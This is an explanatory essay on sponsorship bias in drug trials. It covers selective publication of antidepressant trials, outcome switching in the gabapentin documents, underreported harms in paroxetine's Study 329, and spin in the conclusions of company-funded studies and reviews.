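With five outcomes per trial, readers would typically see four or five successful trials and no failures. In real trials, the number of successes would be lower than the table suggests because outcomes tend to be correlated. For example, patients in less pain also sleep better. But a reader who could see all 20 trials and knew which outcome each had planned to use would again find about one success.

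### What the FDA knew about antidepressants

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has this information for many drugs. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application to sell a drug. The protocol must state in advance how the company will collect and analyse the data. After the trial, the company reports the results using those methods and submits the raw data, which FDA statisticians analyse themselves.

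*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with journal articles on the same trials. Erick Turner had been a medical reviewer at the FDA, and Rosenthal was one of his co-authors. They took all 74 short-term placebo-controlled trials in the reviews, with 12,564 patients, and searched for a matching article on each. If they found none, they wrote to the company.

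The FDA had judged 38 of the trials (51%) positive, meaning that the drug beat the placebo on the planned primary outcome. It judged 24 negative. Turner and colleagues classed the other 12 as questionable because they were neither positive nor clearly negative.

| FDA's view of the trial | Published in line with that view | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38) | 37 | – | 1 |
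| Questionable (12) | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative (24) | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) looked positive in the journals. Eleven of those 48 had failed to show a significant benefit on their planned primary outcome, but their articles presented another, positive result as the main one. Nine of these articles left out the result for the planned outcome, and the other two gave it less prominence.

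Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes, measured as the drug's advantage over placebo in standard deviations. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32% higher. The exaggeration for individual drugs ranged from 11% to 69%. If patients' scores on a depression scale had a standard deviation of 8 points, the drugs' average advantage would be about 2.5 points in the FDA's data and 3.3 points in the journals.

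They also report that, in the FDA's data, the published trials alone had an average effect of 0.37. So, roughly speaking, leaving out trials raised the average from 0.31 to 0.37, and changes within the published articles raised it further, to 0.41. Even if every missing trial had been published, a good part of the exaggeration could have remained.

Unlike the useless drug in the example, these antidepressants had a modest benefit, and selective reporting made it look larger. If they had done nothing, the FDA should have seen at most about four positive trials, but it saw 38. Each drug also beat placebo when its trials were pooled.

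The missing trials were not noticeably smaller than the published ones, so size does not explain their absence. But some may have had other flaws or appeared only in articles that covered several trials, which Turner and colleagues excluded. They also couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the papers or journals had rejected them. Doctors reading the journals see the same exaggeration either way, but only the companies' choices would count as sponsorship bias.

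### Newer antidepressants

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up, covered 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had again judged half of the trials positive, and all 15 of these were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were published in a way that agreed with the FDA's judgment, six remained unpublished, and two appeared only in a combined article with a positive result. For the older drugs, the share published in agreement with the FDA was 11% (four of 37 trials in the follow-up's count, three of 36 in the original paper's).

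The average effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's data and 0.29 in the journals, which is half the earlier gap of 0.10. The proportional improvement is smaller, because the journals exaggerated the effect in the FDA's data by about 21%, compared with 32% before. The gap disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. This is only partly reassuring, because the FDA approves doses partly on how well they did in trials, so there were fewer bad results to hide.

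The eight missing or misreported trials involved only two of the four drugs. One was vilazodone. The FDA had seen seven trials of it, five of them negative, but journals published only two, both positive. For the two newest drugs, journals published every trial in line with the FDA's view of the results. Journals and the law had begun to require companies to register trials by then, which may have helped, but with only four drugs, the difference could also reflect the practices of a few companies.

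### Gabapentin and the company's own documents

The FDA's files are much less useful when a company promotes a drug for a use that it never asks the FDA to approve. Parke-Davis, which Pfizer later acquired, sold gabapentin (Neurontin) for epilepsy and ran trials of it for migraine, bipolar disorder and several kinds of pain. The evidence about these trials comes from internal documents that Pfizer had to produce in a lawsuit over the drug's marketing.

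In 2009, Swaroop Vedula, Kay Dickersin and their colleagues published a comparison of the documents with the journal articles. They had documents for 20 trials, of which 12 had been published. According to the summary in NEJM Clinician, the primary outcomes in eight of the 12 articles differed from those the company had specified in advance. Six articles introduced a new primary outcome, and five omitted at least one of the planned ones.

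The protocols for the 12 published trials specified 21 primary outcomes. The articles omitted six of these and reported four as secondary outcomes. Of the 28 primary outcomes that the articles reported, 12 were new. Whenever the planned primary outcome was not statistically significant, the company either did not report the trial in full or reported it with a changed primary outcome.

Pfizer rejected these findings. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *Trial Data on Anti-Seizure Drug Might Have Been Manipulated*, it denied trying to mislead doctors and said the study grew out of a report by an expert witness for the other side. That witness was Dickersin, which is a reason to check the study carefully, but the comparison rests on the company's own protocols, so it depends less on her opinion than most expert evidence does.

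Gordh, Jensen and Kalso had run one of the trials, which studied pain from nerve injuries. In *Reporting of Trials of Gabapentin* (2010), they denied that their article had introduced any new primary outcomes. If they were right, the number of mismatched articles would fall by at most one.

The documents also contain evidence about motive, which the FDA's files could not provide. *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases* (Vedula, Goldman and colleagues, 2012) describes a 1996 marketing assessment for migraine. The assessment advised the company not to seek approval for this use, because the application would come too close to the end of the patent. It recommended instead that the company run trials for publication and publish the results "if positive".

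In a later trial on nerve pain in people with diabetes, gabapentin was not significantly better than placebo on the primary outcome. Marketing staff wanted to hold back the results until two positive trials had appeared. One manager wrote that they were "not interested at all in having this paper published because it is negative". A manuscript was submitted to two journals in 2002, more than two years after the company's internal report. Both rejected it, and their reviewers were worried about the trial's methods and company bias. The results appeared in 2003 in a review that pooled five company trials and claimed an overall benefit.

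Turner's question was about companies and journals, and in this trial, at least, both contributed. Delaying publication can also have some of the same effect as not publishing. Pfizer knew by September 2001 that another nerve-pain trial had missed its primary outcome, but the full results did not appear until August 2008.

As with rofecoxib, the documents cover only one drug. Vedula and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine other companies or non-profit sponsors, so they could not say whether the behaviour was specific to industry.

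### Choosing among analyses

A company can keep the planned outcome and still change the result by analysing it differently. Hróbjartsson and colleagues recommend that a protocol specify four things about each outcome:

- what to measure
- whether to use the final score or the change from the start
- how to combine patients' scores, such as by a mean or by the proportion who improved
- when to measure it

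The protocol should also define which patients to include and how to handle missing data. With just two reasonable options for each of these six choices, there are 64 (2⁶) ways to analyse a single trial. Most will give similar results because they use much the same data, but if the result is close to the significance threshold, one of them may cross it.

The rules for which patients to include in the analysis were unusually loose in the gabapentin trials. The standard approach, intention-to-treat analysis, counts all randomised patients in their assigned group, whether or not they took the drug, so a company cannot improve its results by leaving out patients who did badly and quit. Vedula, Li and Dickersin (2013), in *Differences in Reporting of Analyses in Internal Company Documents*, found seven types of efficacy analysis in the protocols, analysis plans and articles for nine trials. They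 also found six definitions of "intention to treat", none of which matched the standard one.

These definitions can exclude many patients. One migraine trial randomised 145 patients, but its article based the main result on 87 of them, in an analysis labelled "modified intention-to-treat". For a trial on bipolar disorder, the internal report recorded 42 randomised patients and the article 25, and Vedula and colleagues could find no reason for the difference. These cases show that readers could not rely on the label to tell them which patients had been counted, though they do not prove that the company chose an analysis for its result.

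The two antidepressant trials that appeared only in a combined article give more direct evidence that a change of analysis mattered. Both tested desvenlafaxine, and neither had a significant result under the planned analysis, which used the last recorded score of any patient who dropped out as their final score. The article pooled the trials and used a different statistical model for the dropouts, and the result became significant. Turner and colleagues pooled the trials by the planned method and got an effect of only 0.10, with an interval of −0.08 to 0.28, so pooling alone would not have made the result significant.

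The article's model was respectable, and a statistician might well prefer it. As the 2008 antidepressant paper points out, the methods agreed with the FDA are not necessarily the best available. Their advantage is that the company commits to them before it can know which will favour its drug.

### Whether companies do this more than academics

Selective reporting can explain the funding effect only if companies do it more than other researchers, or more consistently in one direction. The antidepressant and gabapentin studies include only company trials, so they can't show this. Cochrane's 2017 review compared company-sponsored studies with others and found no difference in selective reporting of outcomes. But the checklist item for selective reporting covers only published studies, and a reviewer without the protocol will often miss a switched outcome.

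More recent figures suggest that academics leave more trials unreported. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* followed 347 trials approved in 2016.

| | Industry-sponsored (181 trials) | Other sponsors (166 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Published in a journal | 77.3% | 65.7% |
| Results posted in a trial registry | 84.5% | 10.2% |
| No results in either place | 8.3% | 33.7% |

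Trials without an industry sponsor were about four times as likely as industry-sponsored trials to have no results anywhere. Most of this gap arises because companies usually post their results in registries and academics seldom do. Journals had no results for 23% of industry trials and 34% of the others. Researchers stopped about three in ten trials early in each group, so abandoned trials probably don't explain much of the difference.

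Companies also have stronger legal reasons to post results. According to *Reporting of interventional clinical trial results in an academic center*, the United States introduced a posting requirement for FDA-regulated products in 2007, and Europe introduced a similar one for medicines in 2018.

Two narrower samples differ on whether industry trials are reported more often than others. In *Trends in clinical research in Saudi Arabia*, sponsors had posted results for 48% of completed industry trials and 4% of the others. *Tyrosine kinase inhibitors for chronic myeloid leukemia* found publications for 12 of 26 industry trials (46%) and 13 of 29 academic ones (45%).

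There is less evidence on switched outcomes. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* found that primary outcomes in the article matched the registry in 77.5% of cases, while secondary outcomes matched in only 27.9%. Industry-funded trials did better on some reporting measures and worse on another.

These figures make it hard to argue that companies now hide more trials than academics do, but they don't show what the missing trials found. An academic may leave a trial unpublished because the money ran out or a colleague moved away. If such reasons are unrelated to the results, information is lost but the published evidence isn't biased. Academics probably also leave out some trials because of their results, since positive findings are easier to publish. However, a company's missing trials usually concern a product it sells,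 so if the company chooses which trials to publish by their results, the errors will favour that product.

To compare companies with academics properly, researchers would have to start with trials known to have failed and count how many from each group were published in a journal. Turner's follow-up did this for companies and found that about half were, at least in a recognisable form. Doing the same for academics would be hard because most of their trials are not part of an application to sell a drug, so regulators have no file to compare with the article.

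## Underreported harms

The studies of antidepressant and gabapentin trials mostly compared how journals and internal files reported benefits. Harms are easier to leave out, because researchers choose one or two measures of benefit before a trial starts but can't list in advance every way a drug might hurt someone.

Study 329, the trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, was fairly typical in planning its analysis of harms in less detail than its analysis of benefits. According to *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015), its planners calculated how many patients they needed to detect a 4-point difference on a depression scale, but made no such calculation for harms. They planned to compare harms mainly with descriptive statistics, such as counts in each group, and the protocol didn't specify how staff should classify harms.

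Trials record adverse events, which are harmful outcomes during or after treatment, whether or not the treatment caused them. Several people's decisions determine whether an adverse event reaches a journal. Someone has to ask about it, and an open question such as "Do you feel different?" usually uncovers fewer problems than a checklist. Staff then replace the doctor's words with a standard term from a coding dictionary and assign it to a part of the body. In Study 329, an antidepressant trial, they coded "sore throat" as pharyngitis, a respiratory inflammation, although a sore throat can also indicate a muscle spasm in patients taking that type of antidepressant. Finally, the authors decide which events to include in a short article.

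### A harm that affects one patient in a thousand

Many trials are also too small to detect rare harms. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 of every 1,000 patients who take it, and nobody on placebo gets it. In a trial with 150 patients on the drug, the chance of seeing no cases is 0.999¹⁵⁰, or 86%.

A single case wouldn't show that the drug was to blame. If the drug were harmless and the two groups were the same size, each case would be equally likely to occur in either group, and the chance of all k cases occurring in the same group would be 2 × 0.5ᵏ. This is 6.3% for five cases and 3.1% for six, so a trial needs at least six cases on the drug and none on placebo for a statistically significant difference. The last column of the table gives the trial's statistical power, its chance of finding a significant difference when the harm is real.

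| Patients in each group | Chance of at least one case | Statistical power |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 14% | Below 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.06% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 8% |
| 7,900 | Over 99.9% | 80% |

The trial would have to be even larger if some patients on placebo also had liver failure. If the rate were 1 in 1,000 on placebo and 2 in 1,000 on the drug, the trial would need about 23,500 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Study 329 had 93 patients on paroxetine and 87 on placebo.

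A report of "no significant difference in harms" is weak evidence of safety, because such a result is easier to get from a small trial. Running a small trial also makes it harder for a company to show that its drug works. Reviewers can partly solve the problem of undetected harms by pooling many trials, but only if the trials report their cases of harm.

### What journal articles leave out

Journal articles about trials often omit information on adverse events. Golder, Loke and colleagues (2016), in *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies*, gathered 28 evaluations that compared journal articles with unpublished sources, such as companies' trial reports and registry entries. In the evaluations that compared published and unpublished versions of the same trials, a median of 46% of the published versions contained information on adverse events, compared with a median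 of 95% of the unpublished versions.

In eleven evaluations that counted adverse events, a reader who relied only on the published versions of the studies would have missed between 43% and 100% of the events, with a median of 64%. Le Noury and colleagues also cite a study of six psychiatric drugs in which journal articles omitted 94 of the 151 deaths in the trial summaries (62%) and eight of the 15 suicides.

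These gaps also affect the reviews that doctors rely on. According to *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients*, 79% of 322 systematic reviews did not include full data on the main harm.

It is less clear how often the missing events would change a drug's estimated risk. Golder and colleagues found 20 pooled analyses that researchers had run with and without unpublished data. Adding the data made 15 of the estimates more precise but usually did not change their direction or statistical significance. In three analyses, an increase in risk became significant, and in one it stopped being significant.

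An article can omit many harms without changing the comparison between groups. If 40 patients on a drug and 20 in an equally large placebo group have headaches, and the article omits half of the cases in each group, the drug still doubles the reported risk. The estimate becomes misleading when the article omits a larger share of cases from one group or combines a harm with unrelated events.

Golder and colleagues warn against concluding from 20 analyses that unpublished data rarely matter. They also acknowledge a bias in the other direction, since researchers who find a large gap between published and unpublished data are more likely to publish their results.

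### Study 329

SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), funded Study 329. Between 1994 and 1997, the trial enrolled 275 adolescents with major depression at 12 centres in the United States and Canada. Each took paroxetine (Paxil), the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. The results appeared in 2001 in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry*, with psychiatrist Martin Keller as first author. The article concluded that paroxetine was safe and effective for adolescents.

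In 2013, a group of researchers asked companies to correct misreported trials and invited outsiders to do so if the companies declined. GSK did not signal that it would correct Study 329, so Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed it according to the original protocol. On a scale from 0 to 52, depression scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The difference was not statistically significant and was well below the 4 points the trial's planners considered meaningful. The original article's significant results came from four outcomes that were not in the protocol. According to the company's trial report, these outcomes belonged to an analysis plan written before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of this but received none.

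The counts of harms also changed.

| Source | Adverse events on paroxetine | Adverse events on placebo | Suicidal or self-injuring patients on paroxetine | Suicidal or self-injuring patients on placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 265 | 207 | 5 | 1 |
| Company's trial report | 338 | 277 | 7 | 1 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 481 | 330 | 11 | 2 |

The company's totals in the second row are doubtful. Le Noury and colleagues also list the company's events by type, and those figures add up to 459 for paroxetine and 307 for placebo. If these higher totals are right, most of the events missing from the article were in the company's report.

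The comparison with placebo changed less than the total number of events did, because the placebo count also rose. Patients on paroxetine had 1.2 times as many events as patients on placebo in the article, and 1.4 times as many in the reanalysis. The more important changes came from a few decisions about how to code and present the events.

One was the choice of words. The company's report and the article both described most of the suicidal events as "emotional lability", a term from the company's coding dictionary. The reanalysis used the dictionary that the FDA now uses, which has separate terms for suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts.

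The article also obscured a large difference in psychiatric events by combining them with headaches and dizziness under the heading "nervous system". It reported 115 events under this heading on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, or about 1.7 times as many per patient on paroxetine. But 54 of the events on paroxetine and 50 of those on placebo were headaches or dizziness. Excluding these leaves 61 events on paroxetine and 15 on placebo, or about 3.8 times as many per patient on paroxetine.

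A third decision was to list only events that affected at least 5% of patients, or five people in a group of 93. This kind of cut-off hides rare harms, and it can also hide common ones if staff code them inconsistently. If 12 patients become agitated and staff code four as "agitated", four as "nervous" and four as "hostile", no term reaches the cut-off.

The reanalysis also counted events that occurred while patients were gradually coming off the drugs, which the company does not seem to have done consistently. These events account for 47 of the 481 on paroxetine.

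Le Noury and colleagues checked the original records of 93 patients, mostly people who had left the trial early, and found 23 events on paroxetine and ten on placebo that were missing from the company's database. These were 14% of the events in the paroxetine records and 13% of those in the placebo records, so the omissions made both treatments look safer but did little to favour paroxetine over placebo.

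### Replies to the reanalysis and its limits

Before the reanalysis appeared, GSK said in correspondence that the 2001 article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors" and denied that it was "false, fraudulent or misleading". According to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025), the authors have denied that the article was ghostwritten, and Keller did not respond to Retraction Watch's request for comment.

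Le Noury and colleagues report that the original authors, and later GSK, also discounted the unfavourable figures on harms because the difference between paroxetine and placebo was not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on how many patients are counted as suicidal or self-injuring. With five on paroxetine and one on placebo, a standard exact test gives a p-value of 0.21, so chance could easily explain the difference. With 11 and two, the p-value is 0.02. Le Noury and colleagues ran no such tests, because they knew of no valid way to interpret them for harms. Even without the reanalysis, a non-significant difference in a trial this small would not have shown that the drug was safe.

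The reanalysis also depended on judgement. Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge that coding three of the suicidal cases differently, or assigning events to different phases of the trial, would change the figures. They classed one of the two placebo cases as only possible. They could read the original records only through a remote desktop, which in practice limited the work to one main reader. At least 1,000 pages were missing.

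Le Noury and colleagues disclosed that two of the reanalysts had conflicts of interest. David Healy had been an expert witness for people suing GSK over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid Jon Jureidini for expert analysis in a case about Study 329. The team reduced the risk of bias by coding events without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and it made its data available to others. The finding about headaches and dizziness requires even less trust in the reanalysts, because it uses the original article's counts.

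The legal and editorial consequences came slowly. In 2004, New York's attorney general sued GSK for fraud, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported trial data, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*. In 2012, GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges and allegations, including that it had unlawfully promoted paroxetine for adolescents and helped prepare a misleading article about the trial. The journal published its first warning, an expression of concern, in September 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued for a retraction. A judge later dismissed that lawsuit, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’*.

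### Whether sponsors underreport harms more than others

Study 329 shows how harms can go unreported in a sponsored trial, but there is no independent trial to compare it with. Most of the evaluations that Golder and colleagues gathered have the same limitation, because they compared published and unpublished versions of studies rather than company-funded studies and studies with other funders.

*Adverse effects of inhaled corticosteroids in funded and nonfunded studies* (2007) compared 275 manufacturer-funded studies of these asthma drugs with 229 that had no drug-company funding. The drugs' possible harms include slower growth and weaker bones, according to HealthDay's *Drug Company-Funded Asthma Drug Studies More Positive* (2007).

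Of the manufacturer-funded studies, 34.5% found a statistically significant difference in adverse effects, compared with 65.1% of the others (ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.64). But the manufacturer-funded studies more often had features that made harms less likely to appear, such as the doses they used. After adjustment for these features, the ratio was 0.94 (0.77 to 1.15), which is compatible with no difference.

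The adjusted ratio is the better guide to reporting because it compares studies that had similar chances of finding harm. It gives little sign that manufacturers concealed what their studies found. But the adjustment also removes the effect of any influence a company had on the design. If a company picked a low dose because it expected fewer side effects, the unadjusted ratio would reflect that choice and the adjusted one would not. The company might also have picked the low dose because doctors normally prescribed it.

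The studies differed more clearly in how they interpreted harms. Among those that found a significant increase in adverse effects, authors with manufacturer funding concluded that the drug was "safe" 3.68 times as often as authors without it (2.14 to 6.33).

Golder and Loke (2008), in *Is there evidence for biased reporting of published adverse effects data*, found only six evaluations that compared harms by funding source, including the one on asthma drugs. In a survey of 370 trials, those with industry sponsors reported adverse effects more completely than the others. For two products, manufacturer-funded studies found a lower likelihood of harm, but this came from unplanned subgroup analyses. Four of the six evaluations found that authors with industry funding were more likely to conclude that a drug was safe. Golder and Loke concluded that industry funding might not be a major source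 of bias in the raw data on harms, but they were concerned about how the data were interpreted.

Later evidence has not overturned this. Cochrane's pooled estimate rests on four papers and is compatible with no difference. Companies may even make some harms easier to find, because they post results in registries much more often than academics do, and registries tend to contain more information on adverse events than journal articles do.

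The evidence therefore supports the claim that journal articles underreport harms in general, but not that sponsored articles do so more than others. A moderate difference could still exist, since so few studies have looked for one. Sponsors can benefit even if they underreport harms no more than academics do. If every article omits half of a drug's side effects, the drug looks safer than it is, and its manufacturer gains from the independent trials as well as its own.

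## Conclusions that go further than the data

The studies of asthma drugs suggested that company funding affects how authors interpret harms more than which harms they report. Do authors with company funding also judge the same numbers on benefits more favourably than other authors do?

In 2010, Isabelle Boutron and her colleagues published an influential definition of spin for trials whose primary outcome was not statistically significant. They defined it as the use of "specific reporting strategies, whatever their motive" to present the treatment as beneficial despite that result, or to distract readers from it (quoted in Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017, *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*). According to *“Spin” in wound care research*, Boutron and her colleagues accepted that spin could come from ignorance or unconscious bias as well as from an intent to deceive.

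Unlike the hidden results of the gabapentin trials, the disappointing result in an article with spin usually appears somewhere in the text, but the abstract or conclusion draws attention away from it. Chiu and colleagues describe 43 reports of wound-care trials with no clear primary outcome. Of these, 32 included at least one non-significant outcome in the main text, but only 12 did so in the abstract.

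### Two abstracts from the same data

Suppose a company runs a trial to show that its new tablet relieves back pain better than an older painkiller, and each drug goes to 150 patients. A fair abstract might read:

> We compared a new tablet with an older painkiller in 300 adults aged 18 to 60 with chronic back pain. After twelve weeks, pain on a 100-point scale (the primary outcome) had fallen by 20 points with the new tablet and 22 points with the older drug. The difference was not statistically significant (95% CI 6.5 points in favour of the older drug to 2.5 in favour of the new one). Sleep quality, one of six secondary outcomes, improved more with the new tablet. Dizziness affected 20% of patients on the new tablet and 8% on the older drug. The trial did not show that the new tablet relieves pain better than the older drug, and the new tablet caused more dizziness.

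The company's authors could instead write:

> We compared a new tablet with an older painkiller in 300 adults with chronic back pain. The new tablet improved sleep quality significantly more than the older drug (p = 0.03). It also reduced pain by 20 points from the start of the trial (p < 0.001), which was equivalent to the reduction with the older drug. The new tablet offers effective pain relief with the added benefit of better sleep, and is an important first-line option for patients with chronic pain.

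Every number in the second abstract is correct, but the abstract begins with a secondary outcome and omits that pain was the primary one. Even if the two drugs were equally good, the new tablet would have about a 14% chance of appearing significantly better on at least one of six independent secondary outcomes.

The second abstract also describes "no significant difference" as "equivalent", although the confidence interval shows that the new tablet could be 6.5 points worse. The tablet would have failed a non-inferiority test with a margin of 5 points. Chiu and colleagues found that this misreading was the most common form of spin in several studies of trials with non-significant results.

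The 20-point fall in pain is measured against the patients' own earlier scores, not against the other group. Back pain often improves without treatment, so this figure doesn't show that the tablet had any effect.

The abstract leaves out dizziness, though a table in the article may still report it. Finally, the authors recommend the tablet for chronic pain in general, although they tested it only for back pain, in people aged 60 or younger, for twelve weeks.

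*Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* lists ten types of spin from Boutron's classification, and the second abstract contains at least four of them. Boutron and her colleagues examined 72 trials with non-significant primary outcomes and found spin in 68% of the published abstracts and 61% of the main texts.

*Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues, 2026) gives recent examples from research on myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. In one trial, the treatment did not significantly delay the cancer's progression (p = 0.477). The trial's investigators attributed this partly to differences between the groups at the start, and still called the treatment an "important" option.

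### Recommendations after allowing for the results

These examples don't show that funding makes spin more likely. Company-funded trials might have more favourable conclusions because they have better results. Als-Nielsen and colleagues tested this explanation in *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials*, using 370 trials from 25 meta-analyses in Cochrane reviews. They recorded whether each trial's authors recommended the experimental drug as the treatment of choice.

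| Funding | Trials recommending the experimental drug |
|---|---|
| Non-profit organisations | 16% |
| Not reported | 30% |
| Non-profit and for-profit | 35% |
| For-profit organisations | 51% |

They then used a regression, which in effect compares trials with similar treatment effects and adverse events but different funders. The model also adjusted for methodological quality, the control treatment, sample size and other factors. The odds of a recommendation were still 5.3 times as high with for-profit funding as with non-profit funding (confidence interval 2.0 to 14.4). The percentages in the table give an unadjusted odds ratio of about 5.5, so differences in results explained very little of the gap.

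The adjustment may have been incomplete, however. Als-Nielsen and colleagues measured the treatment effect on a single outcome, which they took from the Cochrane meta-analysis and used for every trial in it. Authors who recommended a drug might have judged it by another outcome on which it did better. The adjustment for adverse events relied on published papers, which often omit many of these events.

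### Reviews of blood-pressure drugs

In *Financial ties and concordance between results and conclusions in meta-analyses*, Yank, Rennie and Bero (2007) separately assessed the results and conclusions of 124 meta-analyses of blood-pressure drugs. They counted a result as favourable if it was statistically significant in the drug's favour. Forty-nine of the meta-analyses had financial ties to a single drug company, through their funding, their authors or the journal supplement that published them.

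Yank and colleagues found that a meta-analysis's ties to one company predicted favourable conclusions but not favourable results. After adjustment for the quality of the meta-analysis, the odds of a favourable conclusion were 5.11 times as high with such ties (95% CI 1.54 to 16.92). Of the 49 meta-analyses with these ties, 27 (55%) had favourable results and 45 (92%) had favourable conclusions. Results and conclusions agreed much better in the meta-analyses with non-profit funding. The researchers also blamed editors and peer reviewers, who must have read the mismatched conclusions before publication.

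The coding is the weak point. One researcher, who knew about the financial ties, coded all the papers. A second, who did not, coded 24 of them, and the two agreed only moderately about conclusions. In a letter to the *BMJ*, *How valid were the assessments of concordance between results and conclusions?* (2011), a critic describes spot-checking a few papers. One of the mismatches the critic found was a paper coded as favouring losartan, although its discussion described losartan and three similar drugs as comparable. The critic's company writes manuscripts for drug companies, but anyone can check the example.

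A *BMJ* editorial, *Influence of pharmaceutical funding on the conclusions of meta-analyses*, acknowledged that the coding was subjective but considered the key findings likely to be robust, which is only partly right. The published odds ratio before adjustment, 4.09, implies that 55 of the other 75 meta-analyses (73%) had favourable conclusions. If two of the 45 favourable conclusions in the company group were miscoded and all the other coding was correct, that odds ratio would fall to 2.6 and its confidence interval would include 1. The gap between results and conclusions within the company group is more robust, because at least 18 papers had favourable conclusions without favourable results.

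### Pairs of reviews on the same drugs

In *Cochrane reviews compared with industry supported meta-analyses and other meta-analyses* (2006), Jørgensen, Hilden and Gøtzsche made a closer comparison by matching Cochrane reviews with journal reviews that compared the same two drugs for the same disease and appeared within two years of them. The journal review had industry support in eight of the 24 pairs.

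Seven of the eight industry-supported reviews had conclusions, and all seven recommended the experimental drug without reservations. None of the matching Cochrane reviews did, although the estimated treatment effects were similar on average. The difference doesn't seem to arise because Cochrane authors are more cautious in general. Of the seven journal reviews with non-profit or no support, only one recommended the drug without reservations, compared with two of the matching Cochrane reviews.

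Two pairs of reviews show how the judgements differed. Both reviews of the blood thinner enoxaparin pooled the same two trials, with 7,081 patients, and found a significant benefit over standard heparin. The Cochrane review noted that heparin was cheaper and called for trials with longer follow-up, while the industry-supported review cited an economic study in which enoxaparin lowered the total cost of care. The two reviews of the antipsychotic amisulpride shared 14 trials, and both found signs of publication bias in the drug's favour. The Cochrane review qualified its findings because of this, while the industry-supported review dismissed the problem, citing the manufacturer's statement that there were no further studies.

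In other pairs, the two reviews used less similar evidence. The two reviews of the antidepressant paroxetine had 15 trials in common, but 17 others appeared only in the Cochrane review and 24 only in the industry-supported one. Across the pairs, the estimated effects differed by more than chance would explain, though the differences averaged roughly zero. Jørgensen and colleagues also knew which reviews were from Cochrane, and two of the three worked at a Cochrane centre.

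Jørgensen, Maric and colleagues (2008), in *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support*, got a weaker result from a broader comparison of 39 meta-analyses published in 2004, which they did not match by drug. Four of the ten with industry support recommended the experimental drug without reservations, compared with four of the 18 with non-profit or no support, a difference that chance could easily produce. They judged that the data supported the conclusions in nine of the ten industry-supported meta-analyses and 15 of the 18 others. The clear difference was in the quality of the methods, with a median score of 2.5 out of 7 with industry support and 6 without.

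### Why conclusions are better evidence of bias than results

If sponsored trials have better results, the companies may have tested better drugs. But a better drug should improve a trial's conclusion only by improving its data. When company-funded authors recommend a drug more often than other authors with similar data, the quality of the drug can't explain the difference. The effects of dose, comparator and patient selection should already be in the results, so these choices can't easily explain it either, and the main remaining explanation is the authors' judgement.

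This makes the comparison of conclusions the cleanest evidence of bias in research on the funding effect. Cochrane's pooled finding that conclusions match results less often in sponsored studies also suggests bias. The enoxaparin reviews come closest to an ideal comparison because they pooled exactly the same trials. Als-Nielsen's regression only approximates one because it depends on how well the researchers measured the results.

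A difference in judgement doesn't show whose judgement was wrong. Some of Cochrane's reservations were about price, which a reader who cares only about whether a drug works could reasonably ignore. A drug that works no better than its rival may also deserve a recommendation if it is safer. But if recommendations can be predicted from who funded the study and not from its data, readers should give them less weight than the data.

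### Whether spin and funding labels change readers' minds

In 2014, Boutron and her colleagues published a randomised experiment in which cancer researchers rated abstracts of cancer trials, written with or without spin. According to Chiu and colleagues, researchers who read the versions with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial (0.07 to 1.35) on a scale from 0 to 10. They also rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous, but were more interested in reading the full article.

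The effect on perceived benefit is modest, and its confidence interval nearly reaches zero. The experiment also measured readers' opinions of an abstract, not their decisions about patients. Still, the readers knew the field, and many doctors read only a paper's abstract.

Spin might do less harm if doctors already discounted company-funded research. In 2012, Aaron Kesselheim and his colleagues tested whether they do, using abstracts of invented trials. *Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials* (Hughes, Van Bakel and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. Kesselheim's team randomly labelled each trial as funded by a drug company, funded by the federal government, or unfunded. Specialists in internal medicine rated the methods as worse when the label named a company, although the abstracts were otherwise identical.

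Doctors discount company-funded trials, but this is a poor remedy for spin. They discount well-reported and badly reported trials alike, and they doubt the methods, which are usually at least as good in sponsored trials as in others. The readers in Boutron's study also thought more highly of the treatment even as they thought less of the trial, so doubting a study may not protect a reader from its wording. Hughes and colleagues argue that doctors should judge trials by their methods instead of their funder. This would be fairer to the trials, but doctors would still miss spin unless they also compared the conclusion with the primary outcome.

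### Spin without industry funding

Authors without company money also have reasons to oversell their findings, such as the hope of publishing in a better journal. Chiu and colleagues pooled seven reports, covering 1,110 studies, that compared how often spin occurred by funding source. Spin was about equally common in studies with and without industry sponsorship (risk ratio 1.08, interval 0.87 to 1.34). Bero co-wrote this analysis, as well as the blood-pressure study and the Cochrane review.

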